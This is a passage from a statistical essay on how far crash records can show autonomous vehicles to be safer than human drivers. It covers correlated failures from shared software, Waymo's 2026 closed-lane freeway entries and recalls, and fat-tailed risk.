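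It is hardest to estimate how deadly an AV's own mistakes are, because they may be unlike human ones. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain, but the crash could easily have killed them.

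Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it doesn't cover freeways and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit, so the contact rule is the same for Waymos and human drivers, but it leaves out crashes that a badly placed AV can cause without being touched.

Mechanical failures are another possibility. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* looked at 45 serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off. The passenger had a minor injury. Losing a wheel at freeway speed could do much more damage, but there are too few such cases to estimate how often they would be fatal.

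Suppose the software had a fault that killed somebody once every 56 million miles and caused no other crashes. That fault alone would give the fleet a human driver's rate of fatal crashes. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would add about five crashes to the 183 with injuries. Nobody would notice that in the injury rate, because chance commonly moves a count of that size by about 13. The deaths would probably reveal the fault, since the chance of no deaths over that distance is less than 1 per cent. If the fault killed half as often, the chance of no deaths would be 9 per cent, so Waymo's record isn't yet long enough to rule that out.

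### Near misses and simulations

Hars also wanted to count dangerous situations, because they happen much more often than crashes. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to do this. Researchers can record the time to collision, which is how many seconds remain before two vehicles hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. They keep only the closest calls, say those under one second, and extend the pattern to zero, where there is a crash. The usual formula for the chance that a near miss gets closer by a further $x$ seconds is

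$$P=\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how fat the tail is. When $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-x/\beta}$.

With $\beta=0.1$ seconds, half of the near misses come no closer than about 0.93 seconds whether $\xi$ is 0 or 0.2, so telling the two curves apart would take a lot of data. But the chance that a near miss ends in a crash is 1 in 22,000 with $\xi=0$ and 1 in 243 with $\xi=0.2$. The method also assumes that crashes are near misses that went a little further, but a car that never detects a pedestrian may hit them without a series of close calls first. And the method predicts crashes, so estimating deaths still requires the share of crashes that are fatal.

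Simulations face a similar problem with the tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and how much it should vary. They then measured how far the real acceleration was from the prediction, in predicted standard deviations. If $\delta$ is the chance of a deviation larger than $\sigma$, their model is

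$$\sigma=a(\delta^k-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k},$$

with $a$ positive and $k$ negative. This is the near-miss formula with $\xi=-k$, except that they fit it to all the driving and not just to the extremes. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts, while the power law came close to the observed frequency. Simulations that used it also produced realistic crash rates for both human drivers and AVs.

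The comparison probably exaggerates how badly the normal distribution fits. In one data set, the fitted curve puts 21 per cent of accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction. That can't happen if the predicted standard deviations are right, because no distribution can have more than 4 per cent of its values that far out. So some of the discrepancy comes from predicting too little variation, not from the shape of the tail. Several of the "AV" data sets also record adaptive cruise control, which is driver assistance rather than self-driving. The model also assumes that one curve covers both everyday variation and the worst failures, although a failure such as a wheel falling off is a different kind of event from everyday variation.

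To study deaths directly, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. That is good evidence that Waymo would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause. But all of these crashes began with human mistakes, so the test couldn't show deaths that only an AV would cause.

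## What shared software does to the sample

When an AV makes a mistake that no human would make, every other car running the same program may be prone to the same mistake. For this reason, Al doubted that GM's 22 crashes were independent events.

Shared software can tie crashes together in three ways, and Al's comment mixes them up. First, the cars share one unknown failure rate. Second, they share failure modes (specific ways of going wrong), so if no car in the fleet has met the conditions that trigger one, they all look safer than they are. Third, one event, such as a faulty map update, can make many of them fail at the same moment.

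### One unknown failure rate

Suppose we have no idea how often the AV is to blame, and treat every value of its share of the fault, $s$, between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given $s$ the crashes are independent, and the chance that the AV is at fault in none of the 22 is $(1-s)^{22}$. Averaging over all the possible values of $s$ gives

$$\int_0^1(1-s)^{22}\,ds=\frac{1}{23}.$$

So the record has a probability of about 4 per cent, instead of 1 in 4.2 million. We can get the same answer without calculus by drawing 23 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is $s$, and each of the other 22 decides one crash, with the AV at fault if the number is below $s$. The AV is blameless in all 22 crashes only if $s$ is the smallest of the 23 numbers, which has a probability of 1 in 23 because each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

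This is a simple case of the beta-binomial model, in which the probability behind a binomial count is itself a random draw. The draw comes from a beta distribution, one of a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the flat one used here. The chance of a clean record depends heavily on which curve we choose. If we think the AV's share is probably near a half, with about two-thirds of the probability between 39 and 61 per cent, the chance is roughly 1 in 12,000.

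Al was therefore right that the coin calculation gives the wrong probability for the record if we don't know the AV's share of the fault. But this doesn't help a sceptic, because Quiggin's conclusion about equal blame still holds. The figure of 1 in 23 is much higher than the coin calculation's because it includes programs that are hardly ever to blame, and those programs produce nearly all the clean records. If every share was equally likely beforehand, after 22 clean crashes there is a 95 per cent probability that the AV's share is below 12.2 per cent, and a 1 in 8.4 million probability that it is above one half.

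Engineers who assess safety software reason in the same way. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) treat a program as a random draw from a population of possible programs, some more reliable than others. Testing narrows down which program was drawn. They use the ordinary binomial formula for the number of failures, given the program's true failure probability.

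The crashes depend on each other in one sense, because each verdict changes our forecast for the next. Before the first crash, we would have given the AV a 50 per cent chance of being blameless in it. After 22 crashes in which it was blameless, we would give it a 23/24 chance, or 96 per cent, of being blameless in the next. Without this kind of dependence, we could not use past crashes to predict future ones.

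Shared software is an advantage when we pool miles. Suppose 100 AVs with the same program drive 10,000 miles each, under the same conditions, without a crash. Together they have tested one program for a million miles, so the upper bound of 3 crashes per million miles applies to every car. If 100 human drivers do the same, the bound applies only to their average. One of them could be far worse than the rest, and that driver's own 10,000 miles give an upper bound of 300 crashes per million miles.

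### Situations missing from the record

A program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances can still have crashes that follow the Poisson model, provided that the situations it faces arrive independently and in a stable mix. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) represents every situation a program could face as a point in a very large space. The program handles some of these situations wrongly whenever they come up, but which situation comes next is random.

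Al suggested that GM's test drives might have missed whatever triggers a failure. The rule of three already allows for this if the test miles are a random sample of the driving we care about. After a million miles without a crash, the upper bound of 3 crashes per million miles covers every trigger the fleet could encounter, including those it happened to miss.

The bound fails when the sample leaves out conditions the fleet will later meet. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a crash in a dry climate, then moves to a city where 1 per cent of the year's driving is in snow. If its software crashes once every 1,000 miles in snow, snow alone will cause 10 crashes per million miles, more than three times the upper bound. Another 10 million dry miles would lower the bound to 0.27 per million, but the fleet would still have no miles in snow, so we couldn't rule out a crash on every snowy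 mile.

The number of times a fleet has independently met a trigger matters, and it can be very different from the number of miles driven. GM's cars met blocked lanes far less often in the Phoenix suburbs than in the Bay Area, so a million miles in those suburbs would have tested their response no more than about 55,000 miles in the Bay Area. This favours Quiggin, because GM's record came from streets where its cars were tested unusually often.

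It is also hard to say what makes two meetings independent. Suppose 100 AVs drive a total of 10,000 miles through one snowstorm and none of them crashes. If every mile is a separate test, the upper bound is 3 crashes per 10,000 snowy miles, which would rule out the rate of one per 1,000. But the fault may occur only in wet snow that sticks to the sensors. In that case, whether the fault could appear depended on the storm's snow, so all 100 cars together provided one test. After one clean storm, as many as 95 per cent of storms could still be dangerous. After ten, the bound is 26 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent takes 59 clean storms.

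If the fault instead depends on the shape of a junction, 100 cars at 100 different junctions provide 100 tests even in the same storm, while a taxi that passes one junction every day mostly repeats a test it has already passed. Counting the tests correctly requires some idea of what the fault is. This is a more serious problem for a clean record than the shared failure rate, because more miles of the same kind don't solve it.

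### Several crashes from one event

Quiggin did not see how large numbers of AVs could crash at once. Robotaxis have since stalled in groups, so one event could realistically stop many cars, though a mass crash would be much worse than a mass stall.

AVs running identical software don't always fail together. A 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explains that identical copies fail together when they face the same demands, but may not when their circumstances differ slightly. It cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. The second copy tolerated 82 per cent of the failures that software caused, because many of them needed a particular internal state that the two machines didn't share. In another experiment, researchers repeated failed operations with slightly different inputs, and the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99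 per cent, depending on the fault. Conditions for two AVs on different streets usually differ by much more than this, but a bad update or a loss of mobile signal can put a whole fleet in the same position.

Survey researchers have a standard way to allow for observations that come in clusters. Take a cluster of $m$ yes/no outcomes, each a yes with probability $p$. The variance, which measures spread, is $p(1-p)$ for one outcome and $mp(1-p)$ for the number of yeses if the outcomes are independent. If any two outcomes have correlation $\rho$, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs adds a further $\rho p(1-p)$. The total is

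$$mp(1-p)+m(m-1)\rho p(1-p)=mp(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation. It stays the same when we combine many independent clusters of equal size. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Gregorich (2014) gives the example of patients within a clinic, who tend to resemble each other. The results for 22 crashes in one cluster are as follows.

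| Correlation | Variance inflation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 18.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 22 | 1 |

If outcomes within each cluster are perfectly correlated, the effective sample size falls to the number of clusters, as *The Design Effect* notes. Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when a cluster is large. If 1,000 cars are in the same storm and the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.01, they provide as much information as 91 independent cars.

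It would be a mistake to apply this correction to the unknown failure rate when studying GM's program alone, because the 22 crashes are still independent trials of that program. In the example where every share of fault was equally likely, any two verdicts have a correlation of one third, so the correction would cut the 22 crashes to an effective 2.75, and no number of crashes from GM's program would raise that figure above 3. This is the right result for self-driving programs in general, because GM's crashes sample only one of them.

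The formula also corrects only the variance, not the probability of an extreme result such as 22 clean verdicts. With a correlation of 0.1 the effective sample size is 7.1, and using that as the number of tosses would change the probability from $2^{-22}$ to $2^{-7.1}$, or 1 in 137. But models with the same average and correlation, and therefore the same variance, can give very different probabilities. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one toss decides all 22 verdicts, and otherwise each verdict gets its own toss, the correlation is 0.1 and the chance of 22 clean verdicts is 1 in 20. A beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation gives about 1 in 970, which is lower by a factor of nearly 50.

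The difference matters most for rare disasters. One fleet might have 10 separate crashes in an average year, while another has one event every ten years on average, in which 100 cars crash. Both average 10 crashes a year, but the chance of a year without crashes is 1 in 22,000 for the first fleet and 90 per cent for the second. Quiggin appealed to the central limit theorem, which works for dependent crashes if there are enough independent events. The second fleet has only about one event per decade, and having more cars on the road during that event doesn't increase the number of events.

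For a clean record we can work out the correction directly. If crashes come in batches, the rule of three puts a bound on the number of batches, so we multiply by the average number of crashes in a batch, $b$:

$$\text{upper bound on the crash rate}\approx\frac{3b}{M}.$$

If crashes came in batches of three on average, the upper bound on Tesla's injury crash rate would rise from a third of the human rate to about the human rate.

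One car can also produce a batch of failures by itself. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions could make an AV very likely to make a series of mistakes. A first failure might also corrupt the software's internal state and lead to more. They describe this with the overall chance $x$ of a failure on any mile and the chance $\lambda$ that a failure on one mile leads to another on the next. The average run of failures then lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ miles. If $\lambda$ is one half, the average run has two failures, and the bound doubles. A clean record has no failures from which to estimate $\lambda$, so Salako and Zhao use Bayesian methods to account for the uncertainty.

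A large record is much harder to explain away. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the human benchmark, they would have had about 1,024 injury crashes instead of 183. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 32, so the gap is about 26 standard deviations. Clustering would have to inflate the variance about 180 times to reduce the gap to two standard deviations. Injury crashes would have to come in batches of about 180, but Waymo's have accumulated over several years and in several cities. Al's objection therefore barely weakens Waymo's result for ordinary injury crashes on the streets where it has driven. It still applies to a trigger that the cars haven't met on those streets.

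### Crash counts with extra variation

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than the binomial or Poisson model allows. Batches are one cause, and unpredictable changes in the crash rate are another. If nobody knows how much it will snow next winter, a forecast of crash counts has to allow for uncertainty about the weather as well as chance.

Traffic researchers commonly use the negative binomial model for such counts. It starts from the Poisson model but lets the expected number of crashes vary, following a gamma distribution, which is a skewed curve over positive numbers. It does for the Poisson model what the beta-binomial does for the binomial. If the average count is $\mu$, then

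$$\text{variance}=\mu+\alpha\mu^2,\qquad P(0)=(1+\alpha\mu)^{-1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ measures the extra variation. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the model reduces to the Poisson.

Suppose the junctions in a city average 4 crashes a year and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The variance is 12, and 11 per cent of junctions will have no crashes in a given year. Under the Poisson model, the figures would be 4 and 1.8 per cent. Many of the junctions with no crashes are safer than average, but a planner who used the Poisson model would be too confident that any particular one was. If a fleet's crash rate varied that much from one winter to another, a winter with no crashes would give an upper bound of 6.9 expected crashes in an average winter, compared with 3.0 under the Poisson model.

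Researchers estimate $\alpha$ by comparing many places or periods. This works well for junctions, because a city has thousands of them. Comparing a fleet's crash counts across five cities can show how its crash rate varies with the streets, but the same software drives the cars in all five. If the software has a fault that none of the cities has triggered, the counts will show no sign of it.

### Separately written programs

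Al's objection suggests that crashes would be closer to independent if every car had its own software. Engineers once hoped to make software failures independent in aircraft and nuclear plants by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. If each version failed once in 1,000 cases and the failures were independent, two particular versions would fail together once in a million cases.

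Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases.

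Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases at least two programs failed together, and in two cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures. Sharing a university didn't explain this, since the common faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders, giving an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of such systems had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that student's program also shared several faults with others.

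The year before, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why we should expect this. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input $x$. If two teams really do work independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that the programs will meet gives

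$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is what independence would give. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26 per cent of cases rather than the 25 per cent expected under independence. Seeing one coin land tails makes the 60 per cent condition more likely, which raises the chance that the other coin lands tails too.

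The effect can be far larger when hard inputs are rare. In a made-up example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any program, but a few of the others make most programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034 per cent of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times as many. When one program fails on an input, the other has a 64 per cent chance of failing on it too.

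Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs from different AI models, in three programming languages. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs had the same trouble finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

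These experiments matter when we combine the records of different AV companies. Clean records from Waymo and Tesla would be evidence about two programs instead of one, but a situation that is hard for one may well be hard for the other, and it's possible that neither has met it yet. Different programs still help. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. But we can't assume that the remaining failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

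### Causes that human drivers share

Human drivers are a little like separately written programs. They learn from different people and make their own mistakes, but black ice or a badly designed junction can cause many of them to crash. Holidays put many tired or drunk drivers on the road at once. These shared causes make human crash counts overdispersed too.

Suppose a city averages 100 crashes on an ordinary day and 300 on an icy one, with ten icy days a year. The variance of the crash count on a randomly chosen day is then about 11 times the mean, whereas in a Poisson model the two are equal. Human crashes are therefore not independent either, so it would be unfair to correct only an AV fleet's record for dependence.

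We can remove some of this shared variation by comparing AVs and human drivers on the same streets and days. Suppose ice makes crashes five times as common for both, and AVs drive a tenth as far as humans every day. If AVs and humans are equally safe, AVs will have one in eleven of the crashes on icy and dry days alike. The exact test for two counts therefore still works, even though neither count follows the Poisson model over the whole year. It no longer works if the company parks its cars when the roads freeze, because the human count then includes crashes from icy days when the AVs weren't driving.

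Human drivers also have a much longer record, covering many winters and almost every kind of road, so their crash rate already includes the average effect of ice. One person's poor eyesight or bad habit affects only the car that person is driving, but a fault in an AV program affects the whole fleet. Matching the days and streets can't remove that fault from the comparison, because human drivers don't have it. The imaginary fleet that has one mass crash every ten years would still have a 41 per cent chance of going nine years without a crash, and during that time it would look safer than any human driver.

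## Recorded cases of many cars failing in the same way

On 18 May 2026, seven of Waymo's driverless cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where roadworks were in progress in the San Francisco Bay Area. Six cars had done something similar in Phoenix a month earlier. Eleven more entered closed lanes in the autumn, after a recall meant to fix the problem.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, about seven months before its June 2026 recall, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. (A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect. For an AV it usually means a software update, not a trip to a workshop.) Waymo's filing for the recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the first 13 times its cars entered freeway roadworks.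 In Phoenix the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area they either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

The filing for the November recall adds 11 entries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the dates and the number of cars recalled. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing on the software change that Waymo made on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

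| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 (Phoenix) | No fleet-wide limit until after the next entries |
| 19 April | 5 (Phoenix) | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | 7 (Bay Area) | Waymo limited freeway driving again the next day, then recalled 3,871 cars in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo changed its software on 6 November |
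| 9 November | 3 | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars |

In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses AVs in the state, dates an entry by three cars on US 101 to 5 November, not 9 November. The 5 November entry may be a separate event that belongs among the eight, or one of the dates may be wrong. The DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on 6 November. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too.

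### Seven entries in one day

If the entries were independent and happened at a constant rate, the Poisson model would tell us how often to expect seven in one day. From the start of public freeway service to 9 November 2026 is 363 days. Waymo had suspended freeway rides for 37 of them, from 19 May until it began to resume on 25 June, which leaves 326. With 24 entries, the average is $m=24/326\approx0.074$ per day. The chance of seven or more on a given day is

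$$\sum_{k\ge7}\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}\approx 2.2\times10^{-12}.$$

It could have happened on any of 326 days, so under the model the chance of at least one such day is about 1 in 1.4 billion. The model is clearly wrong for this failure mode.

Two weaknesses in the data could make that figure too extreme, but neither is large enough to make the model plausible. Waymo's filings may leave out some isolated entries, because they were written to explain a recall. But Waymo's cars would have had to enter closed lanes about 360 times in the period, 15 times as often as the filings record, for there to be even a 5 per cent chance of a day with seven entries. Waymo's freeway mileage also changed during the year. But the expected number of entries on 18 May would have had to be 3.3, about 45 times the daily average, to give a 5 per cent chance of seven or more, and an increase in driving can't plausibly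 account for that.

The autumn entries are weaker evidence. If 11 entries were spread at random over 40 days, there would be an 11 per cent chance of at least one day with three or more, so the three on 9 November could easily be a coincidence. If three cars also entered on 5 November, the chance of two such days is about 0.6 per cent.

Roadworks could explain the May result without one car's mistake causing the next. If crews close a lane for a night and the software handles some feature of the closure badly, every Waymo that comes past may make the same mistake. Given that closure, the cars' mistakes could still be independent of each other, but the rate of mistakes would be high at confusing closures and close to zero elsewhere. A Poisson model might then work well for the number of confusing closures, but not for the number of cars that enter them.

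The June filing gives the number of Waymos that entered the closures, but not how many passed the same closures and stayed out. If every Waymo that passed on 18 May went in, the closure decided the outcome, and we learn little more from seven cars than from one. If a hundred passed and seven went in, small differences in traffic or position must have mattered a lot. The filing also has no figure for how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so we can't tell from the entries whether Waymo is worse than people at avoiding them.

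### How much the clustering matters

The daily counts also let us measure the overdispersion. Suppose the eight entries between 1 October and 6 November all happened on different days, which is the assumption most favourable to independence. The squares of the daily counts then add up to

$$7^2+5^2+3^2+1^2+8\times1^2=92.$$

Dividing the sum of the squared daily counts by the 326 days and subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 0.277, which is 3.8 times the mean. The 24 entries therefore measure the underlying rate about as precisely as six independent entries would. If three of the eight came on the same day, the variance is 4.0 times the mean.

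The entries happened on at most 12 different days, so the average batch was at least two cars. That is enough to double the upper confidence bound for a fleet with no recorded failures, so the correction is important when failures are few.

Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would easily remain after the same correction. Clustering would have to inflate the variance about 180 times to explain that advantage, compared with only about four times for the closed lanes.

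### A fault with no crashes

None of the 24 entries caused a collision. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the 13 in spring, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said the same of the 11 in autumn. A count of crashes therefore does not reflect the fault. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it would not have included a crash even if one of the cars had hit a construction worker.

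The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported the ban along with the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The two are compatible because the DMV was looking at where the cars had driven, which a crash rate doesn't measure.

The lack of collisions doesn't show that entering a closed lane is safe. If the 24 entries were independent tests, the upper bound on the chance of a collision per entry would be 11.7 per cent. But entries on the same night may not be independent, because the lane may be empty for all of them or full of workers for all of them. If each day counts as one test, there were at most 12 tests, and the bound rises to at least 22 per cent.

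CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their Waymo drove through roadworks. Slade described construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade thought he and his fiancée were going to die. His account suggests how dangerous entering a construction zone could be even without a crash, but a crash database would not distinguish this trip from an uneventful one.

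### Faults that repeat without bunching

A shared fault can cause failures spread over many months. Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and 2024, without injuring anyone, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. NHTSA investigated 22 incidents, some involving "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

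Sixteen collisions in roughly two years is about one every six or seven weeks. Gates and chains are scattered around a city, and cars reach them at different times, so the Poisson model could describe these collisions quite well even though every car had the same fault. The mileage up to 2024 included many encounters with such barriers, so a crash rate calculated from it would already reflect the fault. A crash-free record is less informative about closed freeway lanes, because a fleet may go for months without encountering a closure it handles wrongly, and then several cars may encounter one on the same night.

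A smaller group of failures involved towed vehicles. Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two minor collisions in Arizona, because its software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Two collisions are too few to measure a crash rate, but they were enough to identify the fault. Since all 444 cars had the same software, Waymo could recall them without waiting for more collisions. Ladkin described this advantage of investigation after the Uber death.

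Cruise, the GM unit that owned the cars in Quiggin's 22 crashes, had a much worse failure in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, who was seriously injured. Cruise grounded and recalled its whole fleet. People could hardly have predicted the dragging from the 2017 record, because those cars had backup drivers who could take over after a collision. The 22 crashes therefore offered little or no test of what the software would do next on its own. More crashes of the same kind, with the other driver blamed each time, wouldn't have tested it either.

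### Cars that stop together

The closest recorded events to the mass crash Quiggin asked about are stalls, in which several cars stop and block the road. In April 2024, a group of Waymos reached a road closure in San Francisco that they could get around only by freeway. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Waymo was not then allowed to use the city's freeways without a human driver. The cars pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking several other drivers. Waymo sent a roadside team and said it had cleared the problem within 30 minutes.

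That stall could probably have happened without a programming error. The cars were all under the same restriction and met the same obstacle, so they all got stuck at the same time. Human drivers in the same place could have taken the freeway.

A power cut can affect many more streets than one road closure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's robotaxis shut down during an outage in San Francisco and disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. In both cases the robotaxis faced the same unusual conditions at the same time, as human drivers did. Human drivers would have responded in many different ways, some of them badly, while the same software made the decisions for every robotaxi.

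Stopping is often the safest response when a self-driving car can't handle a situation, but a stopped car can still cause a crash, as happened on US 101 in October 2025.

### One correction for every car

Shared software also makes failures easier to correct. Waymo can change every car after one makes a mistake, whereas only the driver and perhaps a few others learn from a human driver's mistake. Waymo recalled more than 670 cars after one of them hit a utility pole in Phoenix in May 2024, according to KTVU. The second of its November 2026 recalls followed one collision, in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo filed that recall on 19 November, almost two weeks after it had completed the update, The Straits Times reports.

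These corrections can be very fast. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The resulting recall covered some 3,800 cars, and all had tighter weather limits and updated maps by that date, according to a letter from NHTSA. After the entries in May, Waymo took two weeks to install new software on 3,871 cars. Waymo owned all of these cars, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to bring them in.

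An order to stop is simpler still, because nobody has to understand the fault first. California's order covered every driverless Waymo on the state's freeways, and Waymo's own suspension covered freeways in other states. Most of the service could continue, because Waymo's driverless cars could use freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). No regulator could stop all human drivers with a particular fault this way. Taking one drunk driver off the road doesn't stop the others, and closing the freeway would stop sober drivers too.

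A correction that reaches every car may still not work. Waymo improved its response to closures after the April entries, but seven cars drove between the cones in May. The June update was meant to make the cars recognise roadworks better, give roadworks more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in a work zone. Eleven more entries followed, three of them after the further change on 6 November. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the November recall. Similarly, the interim update for flooded roads reached the whole fleet in April, but Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May.

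Stops also come too late to prevent the first failures. Waymo limited freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May, which is quick by the standards of road safety. But if ten times as many Waymos had driven past the same closures that night, and the same share had gone in, there would have been 70 entries before the limit took effect. The larger the fleet, the faster a company has to notice a fault to keep the number of failures down. None of the seven entries led to a collision, but the first night would have been much more dangerous if it had also been the one with workers in the lane.

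## Fat tails: rare failures that a count does not see

Al thought that a fat tail made Quiggin's calculation useless, but never said which quantity had the fat tail, even when Quiggin asked. The verdict in each crash can't have one, because a crash counts as 1 if the AV caused it and 0 otherwise, so no crash can add more than 1 to the total. Al was also wrong to think that Quiggin's confidence required a normal distribution, because the binomial formula gives the exact probability of 22 heads without one.

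Fat tails can still make a comparison between AVs and human drivers misleading. The harm from one event can vary so much that a few disasters account for most of the deaths. There can also be so many rare kinds of dangerous situations that, even after a great deal of driving, most of the risk comes from kinds that no car in the fleet has encountered. In Al's example, subprime mortgages, the individual loans had no fat tail, because a lender can lose only what each borrower owes. The disaster came from many borrowers defaulting together.

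### When a few events do most of the harm

Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall, because a rise is likely to be small and a fall could be large. Similarly, an AV could have fewer fatal crashes per mile than a human driver and still cause more deaths per mile, if its fatal crashes killed more people on average.

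Taleb defines a fat tail by comparing a high threshold with the average of all the outcomes above it. With a thin tail, such as that of a normal distribution, outcomes above a very high threshold are on average only slightly above it. With a fat tail the average is a multiple of the threshold, however high the threshold is. For a power law, in which

$$P(X>K)=K^{-\alpha}\quad\text{for }K\ge 1,$$

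the multiple is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Taleb uses $\alpha=1.15$ in an illustration, which gives a multiple of 7.7. (The 80/20 rule that Quiggin applied to drivers corresponds to almost the same value, 1.16.) If the number of deaths per disaster followed this curve, only 1 disaster in 200 would kill more than 100 people, but those few would cause half of all the deaths. A record of 22 disasters would have a 90 per cent chance of including none of them.

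Ordinary car crashes are nothing like this, because few of them kill more than a handful of people. A fault that makes many cars crash at once could be. To allow for such events, treat total harm as a random number of events, each with a random severity:

$$S=X_1+X_2+\dots+X_N.$$

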